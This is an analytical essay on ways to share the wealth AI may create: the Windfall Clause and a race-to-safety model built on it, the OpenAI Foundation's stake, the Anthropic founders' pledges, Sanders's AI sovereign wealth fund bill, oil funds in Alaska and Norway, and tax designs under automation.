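The $649 million figure is low partly because the profits are worth little today. With the same discounting, a 1 per cent chance of $5 trillion a year is worth about $6.7 billion, and the clause takes almost a tenth of that. Investors who buy shares in an AI developer mainly for the chance of enormous profits would lose about a tenth of that chance's value, however far off the profits are.

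Signing the clause could cost today's leading developers a great deal of money. Suppose investors value a company at $1.5 trillion, and $1 trillion of that comes from scenarios in which it would owe a tenth of its profits. Signing would cut the company's value by about $100 billion, and rivals that had not signed could raise money more cheaply. Only companies that are unlikely to owe anything can sign at almost no cost. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that companies will become less willing to sign as their prospects improve, and call the project urgent for that reason.

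They suggest that companies could hand over shares instead of cash, and give new investors a claim on profits that takes priority over the clause. Switching from cash to shares changes little, because a company that owes $1 billion in cash can raise it by selling shares. Exempting new investors would protect them, but it would also let the owners avoid the clause. Suppose a start-up signs when it has 100 shares and later issues 900 exempt ones to investors and staff. A clause meant to take half of the profits would then take only 5 per cent.

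Like the capital tax that Albrecht criticises, the clause could also discourage useful investment by lowering the return. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that in a world with windfall profits, sharing the gains would matter more than encouraging further innovation. That is reasonable for a company earning over a trillion dollars a year. But a voluntary promise puts only the companies that make it at a disadvantage, unlike a tax, which would also apply to their competitors.

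### Moving or shrinking the profits

A signed clause would be a contract with the body due to receive the money, and that body could sue for it. American courts are fairly willing to enforce promises to charities, even when the donor gets nothing in return. Shareholders who objected would probably have about three years from signing to challenge the clause.

O'Keefe and colleagues address the obvious ways a company could avoid paying. The clause would count the profits of the whole corporate group, so shifting them to a subsidiary would not help. The company could not lawfully pay the money out as dividends first, because it would owe the donation as a debt. If it sold its AI to a company that had not signed the clause, the sale price would count as profit. These rules would not stop its best researchers from leaving to build the next system at a new company that had not signed.

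Profit is also a poor measure of how rich a company has made its owners. Anthropic was briefly worth more than $2 trillion soon after a loss-making quarter, and a clause based on profit would have required no payment. O'Keefe and colleagues consider basing payments on market value instead, which is harder for a company to understate without upsetting shareholders. But a company might then owe money in a year when it made no profit.

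The clause's brackets apply to profit before tax, so a company in the top bracket could owe 50 per cent of a dollar of profit under the clause and another 60 per cent in tax, which is more than the dollar it earned. Applying the brackets to profit after tax would solve this.

The hardest problem is that a company rich enough to owe a windfall might be too powerful to sue. Noema's *Here’s How To Share AI’s Future Wealth* argues that by the time measures to share AI's wealth are needed, whoever controls AI may be able to avoid paying, and citizens may be too weak to make them pay. O’Keefe and colleagues propose that the company should pay its opponents' legal fees and give them access to any AI that would help the company in court. This would make a lawsuit fairer but would not help if the government were unwilling to enforce the verdict.

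### Who would spend the money

The 2020 report sketches three possible recipients:

- a panel of experts that would pay for whatever improved human welfare most, with limits on how much any one country could receive;
- a trust with everyone alive as an equal beneficiary, which could pay out cash or invest it for them;
- a fund that would hire teams to apply AI to the United Nations' development goals.

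Cash is simple and hard to divert, but the charity evaluator GiveWell has found that some health programmes, such as malaria prevention, do more good per dollar. Expert grants need more supervision. Usually, only a state's attorney general can sue the managers of an American charity for misusing its money, so O’Keefe and colleagues suggest giving an outside group a contractual right to monitor the fund and sue it.

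They also suggest that companies might have some say over the spending, to make signing more attractive. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, an essay written in reply, warns that this could make the competition to build powerful AI more dangerous. Without the clause, a chief executive who owns a tenth of the company that earned $2.4 trillion has a $240 billion share of the profit. With it, her share falls to $215 billion, but she may also direct $251 billion of donations, most of which would otherwise have gone to other shareholders. She could not spend that money on herself, but she could spend it on political causes, which many very rich people care about more than personal luxuries.

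The clause would give her rivals more reason to fear losing. Many of them own shares in competing companies through pension and index funds, so they would profit a little from her success. The clause would reduce that profit, and she might spend hundreds of billions on causes they oppose.

One reader replied that the original plan gives the money to independent trusts, not to the chief executive. The essay's author answered that no company was known to have set up such a trust, and that managers would probably have a large say in designing one. The author expects boards to prevent outright theft but little else, since many technology founders choose their own directors or control most of the votes. A better remedy is to fix the recipients in advance, for example by paying everyone the same amount in cash. The chief executive would then have nothing to decide, but the money might do less good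 than it would through expert grants.

### A model in which companies want to sign

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) reach a more hopeful conclusion about the race in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*. They extend a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman in which several companies compete to build transformative AI, and safety work slows them down. Each company chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the company with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability of avoiding a disaster that would destroy everything the companies are competing for.

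Winning without a disaster is worth 1 to a company, and a disaster is worth 0. The model's "enmity", e, measures how bad a rival's victory would be compared with a disaster. If e is 0.5, a rival's safe victory is worth 0.5. When every company knows the others' capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ, the result is

winner's safety level = Δ ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1.

Suppose Δ is 0.2 and e is 0.5. The winner's safety level is then 0.4, so there is a 60 per cent chance of disaster. The leader would like to be more careful, but then the runner-up would gain by overtaking it. If the leader chose 0.5, the runner-up could win by lowering its own safety level to just under 0.3. Winning that way would be worth almost 0.3 to the runner-up, while losing would be worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

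Now suppose the winner has to give two-thirds of the prize to causes that both companies value at 75 cents on the dollar. If the winner is completely safe, the results are worth

- to the winner: 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 0.75 = 0.83;
- to the loser: 1/3 × 0.5 + 2/3 × 0.75 = 0.67.

The runner-up could still overtake by lowering its safety level to just under 0.8, but that would be worth slightly less than 0.8 × 0.83 = 0.67, so it has no reason to. The leader can therefore choose complete safety. Without the clause, the race was worth 0.4 to the winner and 0.2 to the loser, so both companies gain from signing.

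Bova and colleagues find that this holds widely. In their standard case, with two companies that do not yet know which is ahead, their equations give a 23 per cent risk of disaster without a clause. Both companies would gain from pledging the whole prize, provided they considered the donations no more than about 40 per cent as bad as a disaster. Companies gain more from pledging when there are more competitors, because the race is more dangerous. Most would also want to keep their promise after learning who was ahead. The exception is a leader so far ahead that it can already be completely safe and still win, since the clause would only cost it money.

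These results depend on strong assumptions. Bova and colleagues assume that the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, that a disaster would hurt all the companies equally, that no company can earn a windfall without risking a disaster, and that executives understand the danger and act on it. They also assume that the winner pays, although they accept that it might become powerful enough to refuse.

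The size of the pledge also matters a lot. Under the brackets in the 2020 report, a company earning 2 per cent of world output would give away about a tenth of its profit. In the example, a pledge of that size raises the safety level only from 0.40 to 0.43. If the winner decides where the money goes, and its rivals dislike those causes as much as they dislike its victory, safety stays at 0.40. The model therefore supports a much larger pledge than O’Keefe and colleagues illustrate, with recipients that all the competitors agree on beforehand.

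### Sharing through prices

A company could also share its gains by charging less. In *Distributing the Windfall from Transformative Technologies*, Schnidman and Korinek conclude that a developer can do more good by lowering its prices than by making large profits and giving them away.

High prices turn away customers who would have benefited. Suppose a service costs $10 per customer to provide, and three customers value it at $100, $50 and $20. If the company must charge everyone the same price, it profits most by charging $100. It then sells to one customer and can donate the $90 profit. If it charges $10, it has no profit to donate, but the three customers gain $90, $40 and $10, a total of $140.

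The company could also vary its prices, charging wealthy customers a little above cost so that a clinic in a poor country could pay $2. Drug companies already sell some medicines this way. This works only if the clinic cannot resell the service, and resale is easier to prevent with a personal account than with a box of pills.

But cheap AI helps people only to the extent that they use it, directly or through what they buy. A business with little competition might keep the savings. Chips are also scarce, so a developer that cut its prices sharply might have to ration its service. Schnidman and Korinek would put research and investment ahead of consumption, because faster growth would leave more to share later. They also warn that competing companies would spend too little on safety. Low prices are probably the better way to share gains while most people still have wages, and cash payments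 become more important as wages disappear.

### Spreading ownership and opportunity beforehand

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a research group that works on public participation in AI, objects that the clause takes effect only after wealth has become extremely concentrated. In CIP's *Predistribution over Redistribution*, Saffron Huang and Sam Manning argue for predistribution, which means giving more people a share in the AI economy as it develops.

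Huang and Manning point out that a windfall would be extraordinary. The Bell System, the American telephone monopoly, had revenue of about 0.4 per cent of world output at its peak in the 1970s, and the American government broke it up. Huang and Manning expect governments to break up, regulate or nationalise an AI company long before its profits reached 1 per cent of world output. They also fear that such a company could overturn or ignore its promise. The two could not both happen to the same company, but either would leave the clause with little effect.

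They greatly understate the clause when they say that a company earning 10 per cent of world output would donate about 1.81 per cent of its profits. Under the clause's brackets, it would donate 1.81 per cent of world output, which is 18 per cent of its profits.

Their own suggestions include listing AI companies on the stock market, so that more people can own shares, and pooling computing power between countries. They also want developers to support more languages before releasing a model, governments to extend internet access to the billion or more people without it, and public incentives to favour uses such as education and health care. Finally, they suggest supporting AI tools that help workers do new things instead of competing with them at their existing tasks.

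These measures could do a lot of good over the next decade or two, but most of them assume that people's work will keep its value. Under full automation, workers would earn nothing from training and better tools, while shares would still pay dividends. A stock market listing alone does not spread those shares widely, because people without savings cannot buy them. CIP presents predistribution as a supplement to redistribution, and on this evidence people would need both.

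### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI began as a charity. In 2019 it set up a business whose first investors could earn at most 100 times their investment, and O'Keefe and colleagues cited this cap as a precedent for their clause. OpenAI replaced the cap with ordinary shares when it restructured in October 2025. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the business and a stake of about 26 per cent. The cap did not last long enough to show whether it would have worked, which is a warning about voluntary limits on profit.

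The OpenAI Foundation had more assets at the end of 2025 than any other American charity, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes a *New York Times* report on the foundation's tax filing. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) divides the foundation's stake of about $167 billion into $140.2 billion of shares and $26.8 billion of rights to further shares.

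In 2025 the OpenAI Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations, or roughly 25 cents for every $1,000 of assets. American law generally requires private foundations to pay out about 5 per cent of their assets a year, which would have been more than $8 billion, but the OpenAI Foundation is not a private foundation. It also started the year with only $14 million in cash, and shares in an unlisted company are hard to sell.

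Its spending has since increased. 钛媒体's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese news report from December, states that the foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over the previous eight months and paid out several hundred million. OpenAI's restructuring plan promised $25 billion, initially for health research and protecting society from AI risks.

In most futures, the foundation's 26 per cent stake in OpenAI would bring in more for charity than the Windfall Clause. Under the clause's 2020 brackets, a company would have to earn about 13 per cent of world output before it owed 26 per cent of its profit. This comparison overstates the stake's advantage, because a shareholder's part of the profit comes after tax and OpenAI may reinvest it for years. New share issues could also shrink the stake. But the foundation already owns its shares, so it does not have to wait for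 a windfall or persuade a court to enforce the clause.

### The Anthropic founders' pledges

Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares in the company, according to its October 2026 share filing (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). If a founder owned 1 per cent of a company worth $1.5 trillion, the pledge would be worth $12 billion. Unlike the Windfall Clause, the pledge does not depend on profits, so it covers increases in share value that the clause would miss.

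The founders can give the shares away without giving up control. A holding company they own together has one special share, which carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, however few ordinary shares the founders keep. That control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. Anthropic created five classes of share and offered only one to the public.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own Anthropic shares, elects a majority of the board and is a partial check on the founders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and expects the founders to run the company indefinitely. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, notes that their control could protect long-term research from investors who want quick returns,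 but leaves decisions about safety and access to a small group.

The pledges could therefore spread a lot of wealth without changing who holds power. If the founders choose the recipients, they would also have the kind of influence that worries critics of the Windfall Clause, although they would be giving away their own money rather than other shareholders'.

### What the law would enforce

No leading AI company is publicly known to have signed a Windfall Clause. The promises companies have made differ in how enforceable they are.

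As a charity, the OpenAI Foundation must use the shares it owns for charitable purposes, and attorneys general can go to court if it does not. But the law gives it wide freedom to decide what to fund and how quickly, and its plan to spend $25 billion does not entitle any particular patient or researcher to the money. An organisation with a signed grant agreement has a much stronger claim.

Anthropic's voting rules are binding because they are part of its legal structure. The trust's powers have no end date, though the company can amend them. Anthropic and OpenAI's business are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. Only shareholders can sue directors who fail to do this, so the wider public cannot sue for a share of the profits.

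It is unclear whether the Anthropic founders' pledges are legally binding, which depends on how they made them. Billionaires who join the Giving Pledge promise to donate more than half their wealth, but the promise is not legally binding. Entrepreneurs who join the Founders Pledge sign a binding commitment to donate part of what they make from selling their shares. Even if the Anthropic founders' pledges are binding, they apply only to the founders' own shares, not to the company's future profits.

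## Public ownership, taxes and dividends

A government can make every large AI company share its gains, not only those that have promised to. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed the most sweeping American plan for this in June 2026. His bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would put half the shares of the country's largest AI companies into a public wealth fund, a publicly owned pool of investments whose returns go to citizens or public spending.

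### How the Sanders bill would work

The bill covers any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI. That includes companies that run large data centres, make AI chips, build advanced robots, or sell models trained with at least 10^25 calculations, a level the leading models passed in 2023. A company such as Google, which earns most of its money from advertising, would have 90 days to split off its AI business, and the fund would own half of that business and none of the rest of the company.

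Companies would pay in new shares. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100 to the Treasury, so its existing owners would then own half the company. The fund would receive half of every class of share, including any with extra votes.

A company would owe the fund more shares whenever it issued new ones to investors or staff, although Sanders describes this as a one-time tax. Suppose a company worth $10 billion, half of it owned by the fund, raises $1 billion from new investors. The company is now worth $11 billion and the fund must still own half, so the fund's stake grows by $500 million. The new investors expect $1 billion of shares for their money, so the $500 million comes from the earlier private owners. Those owners would have a strong reason to want the company to borrow instead of selling shares, or to invest less.

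A commission of seven people would run the fund and vote its shares. The president would choose them from lists drawn up by the leaders of both houses of Congress, and no more than four could belong to one party. Commissioners could not own shares in the companies or have worked for one in the previous two years. They would appoint company directors, who could put workers' welfare, public safety or the environment ahead of profit, and shareholders could not sue them for it. With exactly half the votes, the commission could block any decision that needs a majority but could not pass one alone.

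The Senate sent the bill to its Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it, according to FastDemocracy's *S 4825* (2026). Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) called it unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. If Congress has not passed the bill by early January 2027, it lapses and Sanders would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both houses by then, but they would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

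### What $7 trillion would pay

Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could initially pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. The table includes a check of that figure for 340 million people, a more cautious payout of 3 per cent, and the effect of AI shares falling by half.

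| Value of the fund | Yearly payment per person at 5% | Yearly payment per person at 3% |
|---|---|---|
| $7 trillion | $1,029 | $618 |
| $3.5 trillion | $515 | $309 |

The bill bases each year's payout on the average of the fund's month-end values, so a crash that halved share prices would not halve the payment at once. If shares halved midway through the year, the 5 per cent payout would be about $772. Shares could fall that far, since chip companies lost a quarter of their value in October and November 2026 alone.

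Sanders's office adds that the companies, not the government, would bear the losses if their value fell. This is true in that taxpayers would have paid nothing for the shares, but people who relied on $1,029 a year would still lose half of it.

Finding the cash would be harder than the table suggests. The bill forbids any payout that would require the fund to sell shares, and Sanders told reporters that the money would come from dividends. The fund would receive half of these, so to give it $350 billion the companies would have to pay out $700 billion, or 5 per cent of their value. Large American companies typically pay little more than 1 per cent. At 1 per cent the fund would receive $70 billion, or $206 a person. Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies make no profit. Nvidia is very profitable, but even if it kept earning at its latest quarterly rate and paid out all its profit, the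 fund's half would come to only $384 a person.

The bill lets Congress spend up to 5 per cent of the fund each year, less running costs, but it doesn't guarantee anyone a cheque. Congress could use the money for health care, education or housing instead.

All these amounts are small compared with a wage. A universal basic income, a regular and unconditional payment to everyone, would cost about $4.1 trillion a year in the United States at $1,000 a month. A fund that paid out 5 per cent a year would need about $82 trillion to cover that, nearly 12 times what Sanders's office expects. The bill would therefore supplement people's pay for now and could replace it only if AI companies grew enormously.

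### OpenAI's offer and the White House

Earlier in 2026, OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would invest in leading AI developers and in businesses that use AI, and could pay its returns to American households (SiliconANGLE, 2026). OpenAI has also discussed giving the government shares to start such a fund. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* puts the reported offer at 1 to 5 per cent of the company.

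If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion, the 5 per cent stake it has proposed giving the Trump administration would be worth $50 billion, or about $147 for each American. Paying out 5 per cent of that annually would give everyone roughly $7. The offer would matter much more if other companies matched it. OpenAI hopes they will, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). In July, The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) described the talks as early.

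Trump likes the general idea of a public stake in AI companies. In June he told reporters that it would make Americans partners in the AI revolution and "make 'em rich", and that his economic views were not far from Sanders's on this point. The main difference is that Trump has talked about companies giving stakes voluntarily, whereas Sanders would take them by law.

Trump's advisers disagreed about where the shares should go. Mueller reported in Semafor (2026, *Trump officials discussed structuring government equity stakes in AI companies*) that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put them into Trump Accounts, which are investment accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund. David Sacks, who had recently stepped down as Trump's AI adviser, warned against nationalisation and called Sanders's plan a "stupidity tax" (Ma 2026, *Former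 AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*). Mueller thought the government would probably never get a stake.

The US government puts $1,000 into a Trump Account for each child born between 2025 and 2028, and SpaceX and Elon Musk have promised two SpaceX shares to every active account (Revell 2026, *Trump Accounts explained*). The White House says the accounts held more than $9 billion by 1 December (White House 2026, *Trump Accounts Top $9 Billion*). Bessent said in November that one of Anthropic's founders would soon make a large gift to the accounts (Reuters 2026, *Anthropic founder to make large gift to Trump accounts, Bessent says*).

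These accounts belong to the children, which makes them harder for a future government to take back than a yearly payment. At an annual return of 7 per cent, the government's $1,000 would grow to about $3,400 by a child's eighteenth birthday, which is useful but far too little to live on. The accounts also do nothing for a 45-year-old who loses her job to AI. Anthropic has suggested accounts for everyone, with priority for people whose jobs are most exposed to AI.

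### What Alaska and Norway do with oil money

Sanders cites Alaska and Norway as proof that public wealth funds work. Both governments started with money they were already entitled to. Alaska's constitution requires the state to save at least a quarter of its oil royalties, and Norway saves what it earns from taxing oil companies and from its own stakes in oil fields. Each fund then invested the money in many other industries.

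Norway's fund invests only abroad and owns about 1.5 per cent of the world's listed shares. The government aims to spend about 3 per cent of the fund's value a year, which is roughly what it expects the investments to earn after inflation. The fund is worth more than $300,000 per Norwegian, so 3 per cent is about $9,000 per person a year. The money goes into the national budget, so citizens receive it as public services and lower taxes.

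Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from a state fund since 1982. For decades a formula based on the fund's earnings set the amount, but in 2016, after low oil prices had caused a state budget deficit, the governor vetoed half of the payment. Politicians have decided the amount each year since. The dividend was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025. The first dividend was also $1,000, but a dollar then bought more than three times as much.

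Alaska's fund could afford to pay much larger dividends. It holds over $89 billion, according to Sanders's summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. The state can now withdraw about 5 per cent a year, or around $6,000 for each of its roughly 740,000 people, but most of that goes to the state government. Sanders's bill would give Congress the same choice every year, and Alaska's experience suggests that Congress would often choose other spending over dividends.

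To test whether the dividend discourages work, Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted mix of similar states. They found no fall in total employment, though part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. One likely reason total employment didn't fall is that people spent their dividends locally, which created jobs and offset any reduction in work by recipients. Matthew Berman and Random Reamey estimated in 2016 that the dividend kept 15,000 to 25,000 Alaskans out of poverty each year. In a later study, Berman found that it had substantially reduced poverty among rural Indigenous Alaskans, especially children and the elderly, but that the effect was shrinking.

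This is good evidence that a modest payment to everyone can reduce poverty without causing many people to stop working. It is much weaker evidence about a payment large enough to live on, because hardly anyone could give up a job for $1,000 or even $3,000 a year. Growiec and colleagues report that trials of basic income have also found only small effects on how much people work, but most trials end after a few years, so people have reason to keep their jobs. Whether payments discourage work would matter less under full automation, since output would no longer depend on people working.

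Critics doubt that AI is comparable to oil. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that Alaska and Norway saved money from resources they already owned or controlled, while Sanders would take property from private shareholders (Leddy, in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*). Sanders replies that AI companies built their models from other people's books, code, art and conversations, so the public already has a claim. That is a reasonable argument for sharing the profits, but it doesn't justify a share of half. It also applies more to companies that train models than to those that make chips or robots.

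Oil deposits can't move, but entrepreneurs can choose where to start an AI company. Critics quoted by The Center Square expect the bill to push AI companies abroad. To try to prevent this, the bill would continue to tax companies that move their headquarters but keep the same owners or are still run from the United States. Those rules would not apply to an entrepreneur who started a company in Canada or Singapore.

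### The government as owner and regulator

DeHaven also objects that the American government cannot be neutral towards a company it partly owns. The government already buys from AI companies, taxes and investigates them, and can prosecute them. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, adds that a government with so much at stake would make sure the companies never failed.

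If a safety rule delayed new models and reduced the value of AI companies by a tenth, Sanders's fund would lose $700 billion and the yearly payment would fall by about $103 a person. Officials who proposed such a rule would have to explain these losses to voters.

Governments already have a financial interest in companies through tax. The federal government takes 21 per cent of profits, and owning a half share of after-tax profits would raise its total to 60.5 per cent. This would make an existing conflict of interest almost three times as large.

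The bill would bar the fund from rescuing a failing AI company, and would require the commissioners to consider public safety and publish their votes every quarter. But Congress could still pay for a rescue with other money. Norway largely avoids the conflict of interest by owning small stakes in foreign companies that it does not regulate. An American fund could not copy that, because the most valuable AI companies are American. It could hold non-voting shares, which would limit political interference in the companies. But the public would still profit from weak regulation, and Sanders wants the votes so that the commission can stop harmful decisions.

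A company that voluntarily gives the government a stake may hope for favours in return. Axios noted that OpenAI's talks took place while the White House was still deciding when the company could release its most powerful models widely. A law that took the same share from every company would leave less room for such bargains. But Quartz warns that if the government owned a meaningful part of OpenAI or Anthropic, allies might distrust American AI for the reasons the United States gave for distrusting Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company.

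### Putting everything into AI companies

An ordinary investor would avoid a fund that owned nothing but AI companies. Fortune (2026) noted in June that OpenAI expected to lose $14 billion in 2026, and argued that a stake in companies losing so much looked more like a bailout than a sovereign wealth fund. But the stake would be a bailout only if the government paid for the shares, which neither Sanders nor OpenAI has proposed.

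Owning AI shares in particular would also work like insurance, because the payments would be largest when people needed them most. If AI replaced most workers and AI shares tripled in value, Sanders's fund could pay about $3,090 a person. If AI disappointed and the shares halved, it could pay only $515, but most people would still have their jobs. Growiec and colleagues cite Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, who make this argument for giving everyone shares in AI companies.

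The insurance would fail if AI replaced workers without making AI companies rich. Competition could push the price of AI down so far that most of the gain went to the businesses that used it, or to landowners. A fund that also held shares in those businesses, as OpenAI suggests, would be safer. A fund could also buy small stakes in a wide range of assets, as Norway's does, but it would need money to buy them.

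Growiec and colleagues expect, based on their model, that full automation would make software so abundant that its share of income would fall towards zero, while the owners of chips, data centres and robots would receive almost everything. If they are right, a donated stake in a company that mainly writes AI software would earn a dwindling share of income just when people came to depend on it. Sanders's bill would do better because it also covers chip makers, data centres and robotics.

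### People in other countries

The opening findings of the Sanders bill trace the value of AI to "humanity's collective intelligence" and conclude that the wealth must benefit humanity. But the money would go to Americans, who are about 4 per cent of humanity.

If the fund's $350 billion a year were divided among the world's 8 billion people instead, each would receive about $44. That would hardly matter to most Americans, but someone living on $2.15 a day would have almost 6 per cent more to spend. American politicians are unlikely to win elections by proposing to share the money worldwide.

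Other governments could set up their own funds, but few have a leading AI company to take shares from. The Labour MP Liam Byrne argues for a British sovereign wealth fund in his 2024 book *The Inequality of Wealth*. Such a fund would have to buy any stake in the best-known AI developers, because their parent companies are American or Chinese. Norway already receives a little of every listed American AI company's profits through shares it has bought, but a poor country with no oil money could not afford to do the same.

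Each country's claim could instead depend on how much companies sell there. Growiec and colleagues describe a 2025 proposal by Garman, an emeritus professor at Berkeley, in which large companies would give shares to a country's public fund according to their sales in that country. A company that made 3 per cent of its sales in Indonesia would owe Indonesia shares based on those sales, wherever it put its headquarters or data centres. This would make it harder for companies to avoid contributing by moving. But countries whose people can afford little AI would still receive little, and a company might stop selling in a small country rather than give up shares.

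The Windfall Clause could benefit people in every country, but only if companies sign it. A global capital tax could too, if governments agreed to collect it jointly and share the proceeds across borders. They have never done anything like that on a large scale.

### Which policies still work under full automation

Growiec and colleagues use a simple model of production to compare the main proposals. In the model, making anything requires physical equipment, including chips and robots, and instructions for using it, which can come from people or AI software. The model has three main scenarios.

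In the first scenario, AI remains a tool that people must direct. Inequality rises for a while as AI companies prosper, but human work stays scarce and keeps its share of income, so inequality falls back towards its earlier level. In the second, AI completely takes over some essential tasks, but others still need people. Inequality eventually falls back here too, though the rise may be larger and last longer. In the third, AI can do every essential task, so equipment becomes the only scarce thing and almost all income goes to its owners.

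The table gives the long-run effect of each policy. In the rows for taxes and permits, the government shares the proceeds equally as cash.

| Policy | AI as a tool, or partial automation | Full automation |
|---|---|---|
| No new policy | Inequality rises, then falls back | Income becomes as unequal as ownership of capital |
| Universal basic capital (everyone owns a share of capital) | Ownership and income become more equal | The same, and ownership now decides almost all income |
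| Tax on capital, computing power or robots | Income becomes more equal, ownership does not | The same |
| Permits to build computing power and robots | Income becomes more equal, ownership does not | The same |
| Tax on land or energy | Income becomes somewhat more equal | The same |
| Tax on consumption | Income becomes somewhat more equal | The same, unless AI uses much of what the economy produces |
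| Tax on the use of AI software | No lasting effect | No lasting effect |

Giving people capital and taxing capital can produce the same incomes. Suppose Ana receives $10,000 a year from her investments and Ben receives $190,000. If the government taxes this income at 40 per cent and splits the $80,000 equally between them, Ana ends up with $46,000 and Ben with $154,000. If it instead moves 40 per cent of each person's investments into a fund they own equally, they end up with the same amounts.

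The two policies pay Ana different amounts as the economy grows. If investment income rises tenfold, her share of the common fund automatically pays her $400,000. A cash payment fixed at $40,000 would stay the same unless politicians raised it, and Ben would have a strong reason to lobby against an increase. Growiec and colleagues therefore recommend tying the payment to total capital income. They also think Ben could hide income from a tax more easily than he could recover shares he had already given up.

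If people could sell their share of the common capital, ownership could soon become concentrated again. When Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in 1992, many people who needed money sold them cheaply, and a small number of buyers gained control of valuable businesses. A rule against selling would prevent this, but people could not then use their share to buy a house or start a company, as they could with ordinary property.

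The tax on AI software is often called a token tax because AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text roughly the length of a short word. At first, it could reduce inequality more than a capital tax, because the ownership of AI companies is so concentrated. But software's share of income shrinks in all three scenarios, so the tax would eventually raise almost no revenue.

A tax on consumption would discourage investment less than a capital tax, and Korinek and Lockwood think it should be the main tax while human work is losing its value. It would be less useful later if AI systems used most of what the economy produced to build more machines. Suppose output is $100 trillion and people consume $60 trillion of it. A 20 per cent tax on consumption raises $12 trillion, or 12 per cent of output. If output grew to $1,000 trillion but people still consumed $60 trillion, the tax would still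 raise $12 trillion, which would be 1.2 per cent of output.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, proposes an international limit on the production of robots and computing power. Governments would auction permits to build them and pay the proceeds to citizens. The permits would work much like a capital tax, but would be harder to avoid because companies would pay before they built anything. The proposal would require closer cooperation between rival countries than any other policy in the table. A land tax is also easier to collect than a capital tax, because land cannot move abroad, but less than 5 per cent of income today comes from natural resources.

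These comparisons are useful for ruling policies out, and the case against relying on a token tax is the clearest example. They are much less useful for deciding how large a fund or a tax should be, because the model leaves out how people would change their saving and investment in response. The model also cannot show whether Albrecht is right to worry that a capital tax would hurt workers who still need machines to be productive. The comparisons also assume that people stay in control of AI. If AI systems came to own most capital, a country could look more equal simply because none of its people were receiving the gains. Growiec and colleagues show that the same thing can happen when foreigners own the capital.

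### Taxing the people who build AI

Long before full automation, the government may have to help workers whose pay AI has reduced while most other people are doing well. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models this period with three groups of workers. Some, such as customer-service staff, compete directly with AI. Others, such as machine-learning engineers, are needed to build it. A third group, including nurses and teachers, neither competes with AI nor builds it.

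As AI improves, the pay of workers who compete with it falls, because employers will not pay them more than the AI costs. The pay of the people who build AI rises faster than the economy grows, and the pay of the remaining workers rises at the same rate as the economy. Total output grows, so a tax on the builders could fund transfers that leave every group better off than before AI.

The right tax rate depends on what the tax is for. The numbers in this table are invented, but they follow the pattern Jackson and Kanik find. There are as many builders as displaced workers, and each person earned $100 a day before AI.

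| Stage | Builders' pay | Displaced workers' pay | Tax needed to restore displaced workers to $100 | Tax needed to share the gains equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | $110 | $95 | 5% | 7% |
| Middle | $150 | $70 | 20% | 27% |
| Late | $400 | $40 | 15% | 45% |

The tax needed to protect displaced workers from a loss rises at first and later falls, because the builders become so well paid that a smaller share of their income is enough. The tax has to keep rising if everyone is to gain at the same rate. A government that promised only to compensate people for their losses could therefore cut taxes on the builders while the gap between them and the displaced workers kept growing.

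The result changes if one company controls AI. It would charge high prices and sell less, so AI would spread more slowly. Displaced workers would lose less, but there would also be less to share. At first the company's profits would be too small for a tax on them to cover the workers' losses, so the government would have to tax the builders too. Later, a tax on the profits alone would be enough. Jackson and Kanik find that restoring competition, or taxing away all the monopoly profit, would always leave the builders better off after tax.

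Several of the model's assumptions make redistribution look easier than it would be. Everyone works the same amount whatever the tax, so no engineer responds to a 45 per cent rate by retiring early, emigrating or choosing another career. Displaced workers always find another job, though at lower pay. Because people build the AI, nobody in the competitive version grows rich simply by owning it.

The advice would be useful only while that last assumption holds. AI companies are trying to automate their own research, and if they succeed, the engineers will compete with AI too. The government would then have to collect the money from the owners of the machines.

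## Preventing severe suffering compared with sharing the gains

Taxes, public funds and dividends would divide the gains from AI among people. Even an equal division would leave out farmed animals and any AI systems that turn out to be able to suffer. Some altruists therefore want to prevent the worst suffering first, whoever experiences it. Others would start with the hundreds of millions of people who are very poor today.

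### What counts as an s-risk

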